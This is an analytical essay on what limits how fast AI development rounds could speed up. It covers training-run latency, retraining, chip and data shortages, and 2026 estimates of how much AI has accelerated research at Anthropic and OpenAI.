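Suppose a company overlaps its rounds of self-improvement, starting a new 60-day round every 10 days. It then releases a system every 10 days, six times as often as if it ran one round at a time. But each system builds on one that was ready when its round began, so each generation still takes 60 days. Overlap shortens that time only if a round can take in improvements from other rounds while it is under way.

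Bostrom's formula also doesn't specify how much progress would speed up with extra effort. *Superintelligence 6* looked for evidence in renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980. Charts of technical progress showed surprisingly little response, and some were almost straight lines. This was a quick look at one field, and the new money may have taken years to have an effect.

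A few months of data would not be enough to tell which kind of explosion was under way. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the growth equation would suggest a singularity, but growth rates could keep rising by ten percentage points a month forever without producing one. Ord concludes that measuring generation times directly would help, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report them.

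## What a round of AI development waits for in 2026

AI companies publish little about how long each part of their work takes, but the available figures give some idea of how much of a round depends on thinking. Researchers think of ways to improve a model, then write code and run small experiments to see which ones work. They then train a large model that uses the best ideas, train it further in particular skills, test it and release it.

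### The stages of a round

Training a leading model took about three months, and one to two years passed between one leading model and the next, according to Tom Davidson's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). The main training run therefore took up between an eighth and a quarter of a round of development.

Rounds may have become shorter since. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. But a company can develop several models at once, so each may have taken much longer than the month or two between completion dates.

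The table divides a one-year round into stages and shows how long each would take if the researchers thought faster. Only the 90 days for the main run are based on Davidson's figures, and the other durations are made up for illustration.

| Stage | Days now | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and plans | 45 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Writing code | 60 | 6 | 0.6 |
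| Small experiments | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Main training run | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Later training | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Testing and release | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Whole round | 365 | 271 | 261 |

If researchers thought ten times as fast, this round would be about a quarter shorter, and another tenfold speedup would save less than ten more days. Researchers who thought at a tenth of the speed would need 1,310 days, or more than three and a half years.

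AI has already changed how companies write code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts that people at the company wrote code themselves until 2023, then began to copy short pieces from chatbots, and that from 2025 agents could write and edit whole files. By the second quarter of 2026, engineers there produced about eight times as much code as before, though The Decoder considers the real gain in productivity unclear. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argues that under standard economic assumptions, the extra code implies that coding agents more than double individual researchers' productivity.

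Faster engineering speeds up the whole round by a smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, those figures fit a round in which engineering takes about 35 percent of the time. Even instant engineering would then make the round only about 1.5 times as fast.

### Why a training run has a minimum length

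In the main training run, a model predicts each next token in a large batch of text, and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to improve its predictions. The next batch needs the adjusted parameters, so updates must happen one after another. Within each update, the calculation must also pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) work out how these two sequences of steps limit the size of a training run in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*.

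Adding chips speeds up training at first, because each one can process part of the batch. But the chips then have to combine their results. When each chip holds a full copy of the model, it must receive about two numbers per parameter for every update. Doubling the number of chips that share the batch halves the calculation each one does, but doesn't reduce the data it has to receive. With enough chips, they spend most of their time waiting for data.

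Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that, for a three-month run on 2024 hardware, this waiting becomes a problem above about 10²⁸ calculations, 100 times as many as in the largest run up to then. Faster connections already available at the time could raise the limit to about 10³⁰. At about 10³¹, the run hits a "latency wall", because the unavoidable delays in each update add up to more than three months.

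A rough calculation shows where such a wall comes from. If a model has 100 layers and each layer takes at least 20 µs in each direction, an update takes at least 4 milliseconds. By a common rule of thumb, training uses 20 tokens per parameter, and each token requires about six calculations per parameter. With batches of 4 million tokens, the size of the run then determines how many updates it needs.

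| Calculations in the run | Updates in sequence | Shortest possible run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 4.6 million | 5 hours |
| 10²⁸ | 46 million | 2 days |
| 10²⁹ | 144 million | 7 days |
| 10³¹ | 1.4 billion | 67 days |

The minimum time grows with the square root of the number of calculations, so it is ten times as long for a run 100 times as large. For all but the largest run, the minimum is far shorter than three months. But finishing 10²⁸ calculations in two days would require about 55 million H100s, all working at full speed. A run of that size takes months mainly because companies have too few chips, not because of a limit on how quickly one update can follow another.

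Faster thought would not shorten a training run already under way, but a better idea could shorten the next one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest using larger batches, which would require fewer updates, and models with fewer but wider layers. They expect both to be difficult. They also think better connections between chips would allow runs at most about 100 times as large, unless the technology changed fundamentally.

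The later training depends more directly on how fast the model thinks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. If one attempt takes 100,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second, it lasts 33 minutes, even if many others run at the same time. A thousand updates, each of which waits for a new set of attempts, take 23 days. At 750 tokens a second, they take about a day and a half. Developers can start new attempts before earlier ones finish, but the model then learns partly from the behaviour of its earlier versions. If a system took ten times as long for each thought, this stage could take up to ten times as long.

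### Training each new system from scratch

Some improvements, such as better tools, work with an existing model, but others, such as a new arrangement of layers, require training a new one from scratch. If every round had to include a three-month training run, even AI systems that did all the research could not produce a new generation much more often than every three months. Davidson's note discusses whether training time would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating or only slow it down.

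He measures acceleration by how many times the efficiency of AI software must double before the pace of progress doubles. Without retraining, his central estimate is about five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining, it rises to six. The first five doublings make the research twice as fast. To make the whole round twice as fast, developers must also halve the training time. They can use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of a better model with the same computation.

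Retraining makes acceleration take about 20 percent longer. The delay is larger if progress would otherwise have accelerated very quickly. For example, if one doubling of efficiency would have doubled the pace of progress without retraining, it takes two doublings with retraining.

Davidson's reasoning only works if training runs can keep getting shorter. In the rough calculation above, a run of 10²⁹ calculations that initially took 100 days would reach the latency limit after about eight halvings, when it would last about ten hours. Chips would probably start to sit idle waiting for data well before then.

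Davidson also built a simple simulation, which gives longer delays. It starts when developers have just used 10²⁹ calculations to train an AI system that can do all AI research. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the simulation.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 30 days | Retraining, first run took 100 days |
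|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, because software progress starts at about ten times its 2025 pace. If AI systems took over the research gradually, developers would probably have shortened their training runs by that point, and retraining would lengthen the explosion by closer to 20 percent. If full automation came suddenly, the simulation would give the better estimate.

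Davidson concludes that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. He thinks an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training runs still take three months, but much more plausible if they have already shrunk to a month or less. Large gains from improvements that need no retraining could also speed up the explosion. He calls the note rough and is less confident in it than in his other work.

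The simulation retrains its AI system continuously, so each discovery starts to improve the system immediately. Ord showed that if every generation instead needed some minimum time, capability could not become infinite on any date. It could still grow very quickly.

### Faster researchers with the same chips

AI companies use most of their research and development computing power for internal research and producing training data rather than for final training runs, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Researchers who thought ten times as fast might therefore soon have more ideas than they could test on the available chips.

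Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland proposed a thought experiment about this in 2025. Suppose an AI company has only a week to do its research but has 50 times as many chips as an ordinary company, so it can do about as much computing in that week as the other does in a year. Its staff have far less time to think about each experiment. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress in its week than the ordinary company makes in a year, they argue, should also expect much more progress from a company whose staff think 50 times as fast, even if the total amount of computing stays the same. (Their companies also differ in the number and ability of their staff.)

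A slow superintelligence with plenty of hardware would resemble the company with only a week. Its experiments would finish quickly compared with the time it needs to think about them, so it would probably use its chips poorly unless its better judgement made up for the lack of time.

The argument is weaker for fast minds, because slower thinking can lengthen a project by more than equally faster thinking shortens it. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for chips, staff who think 50 times more slowly make it take more than 25 times as long, but staff who think 50 times faster cannot quite halve it. Someone could therefore believe that slow staff would be disastrous and that very fast staff would help only a little.

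Greenblatt has also proposed a formula in which extra labour always helps, though less and less. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to study how the two inputs combine:

software progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

In the formula, with the same chips, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and 100 times as much makes it about 13 times as fast. In the one-year round above, thinking 10 times as fast made progress only about 1.35 times as fast, and thinking 100 times as fast made it about 1.4 times as fast. The two methods give much closer results for slower thought. A tenth of the labour slows progress by a factor of 3.5 in the formula, and thinking at a tenth of the speed makes the one-year round 3.6 times as long.

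Like the growth models, the formula doesn't distinguish speed from numbers. It also assumes that researchers can always find a way to get more from the same chips, whereas the one-year example assumes they never can.

Davidson argued in another 2025 note that a shortage of chips would probably not hold back an intelligence explosion until its later stages. Better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and test many ideas on small models. As software became more efficient, the same chips could also run more experiments.

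But some ideas work well only in large models. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss this problem in Forethought's 2026 podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*. Their examples are the transformer and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each token. Researchers who could run only small experiments might have tried and rejected these ideas. If the next important advance is of this kind, finding it will take large experiments, and faster thought will save little time.

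### Data that nobody has collected yet

AI systems may also lack the data they need to learn to do research. In Transformer's article, Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that this would slow an intelligence explosion. AI research includes skills that people learn through experience, such as judging which experiments are worth running, managing enormous clusters of chips and making the chips. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads.

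Reed imagines that every employee of the chip maker TSMC wears a camera and explains each step of the job. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings and that their first attempt to train a model on them would fail. He thinks such delays could add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI models, sees a shortage of people skilled enough at devising hidden malicious instructions to build tasks that teach models to resist them.

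Davidson expects AI systems to overcome the problem by learning more efficiently. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so it must be possible to learn from much less data than AI systems use today. But Reed thinks automated researchers may be worst at inventing fundamentally new methods of this kind.

In a written reply, Forethought accepts that a lack of data would slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion. It calls one such delay a "paradigm tax". If researchers replaced the transformer with a new type of model, AI systems would at first be worse at working on it, because they would have no existing work on it to learn from. They could generate millions of practice examples, but this would take time. The same would happen with the next type, so each step would take longer than expected but could still be faster than the one before.

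Whether that follows depends on how the delay changes from round to round. Suppose the first round takes 90 days and each later round takes half as long as the one before, so that ten rounds take 180 days. If the lack of data doubles the length of every round, the ten rounds take 360 days, and each is still half as long as the last. If it instead adds 30 days to every round, they take 480 days, and no round can be shorter than 30 days. Forethought's reply fits examples that AI systems can generate themselves, which could take less and less time to produce. Reed's recordings are closer to a fixed delay, because TSMC's employees would not work any faster.

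### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

Companies began to publish measurements of their own progress in 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work. Naam points out that AI led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but completed none of it entirely on its own.

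OpenAI measured how often its models completed real research tasks inside the company. Naam reports that the models succeeded without help 86 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The rate was about 80 percent for tasks of about 15 minutes, and it was no better in July than over the first seven months of the year. Using a rule of thumb from Epoch AI, Naam estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol should also succeed about 80 percent of the time on four-hour tasks in METR's coding tests. He recognises that the two kinds of task differ, but thinks the gap between 15 minutes and four hours is too large for that to explain.

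These figures suggest that unreliability holds the models back more than slowness does. If a five-hour project consists of 20 tasks and a model completes each one 86 percent of the time, it will finish the whole project without help only about 5 percent of the time. A slower model that completed each task 99 percent of the time would finish 82 percent of such projects.

Naam estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve very quickly. He also says that he could be wrong and that researchers need better data.

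In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

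The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

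In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in a private version of the report was just below two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

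The estimates below cover different kinds of work, and they get smaller as the scope widens from one person's work to the progress of a whole company or field.

| Estimate | What became faster | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Informal polls of Anthropic's staff | Their own work | About 12 |
| Anthropic | Amount of code produced | About 8 |
| METR (Kwa) | Work of individual researchers | More than 2 |
| METR | Improvement of Anthropic's models | About 2 |
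| *My picture of the present in AI* | Overall AI progress | About 1.15 |

METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find such gains hard to judge. Even if staff did work 12 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that a round would be only twice as fast if their work had previously taken up about 55 percent of its time.

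### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration but is very unsure of this figure. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. AI probably explains less of the acceleration in late 2025, when other causes played a large role.

Tadepalli objects that this leaves out the computing power used for experiments. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has a reason to buy more chips to test them. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and computing power doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 percent. Once Tadepalli counts the extra chips, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

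New techniques can speed up progress too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and linked it to reasoning models. So a method people invented could make AI improve faster without making researchers any faster.

METR saw no sign that computing power, data or a lack of new algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This counts somewhat against the predicted bottlenecks, but METR is not confident in the finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't check the evidence, since Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing this material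 could have helped other companies go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

None of these measurements isolates the speed of thought. METR was told that AI helps Anthropic mostly as an assistant. An assistant can save time by writing faster, working on several things at once or making fewer mistakes, so a twofold speedup could come from any mixture of these.

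A company could test the effect of speed directly. OpenAI, for example, could run GPT-5.6 Sol on the same research projects at 50 and at 750 tokens a second, with the same number of agents and the same chips for experiments. If the projects finished almost 15 times faster, the model's thinking speed would be the main limit on their pace. If a typical project took 72 days instead of 100, the model would have spent only about 30 of the original 100 days writing tokens.
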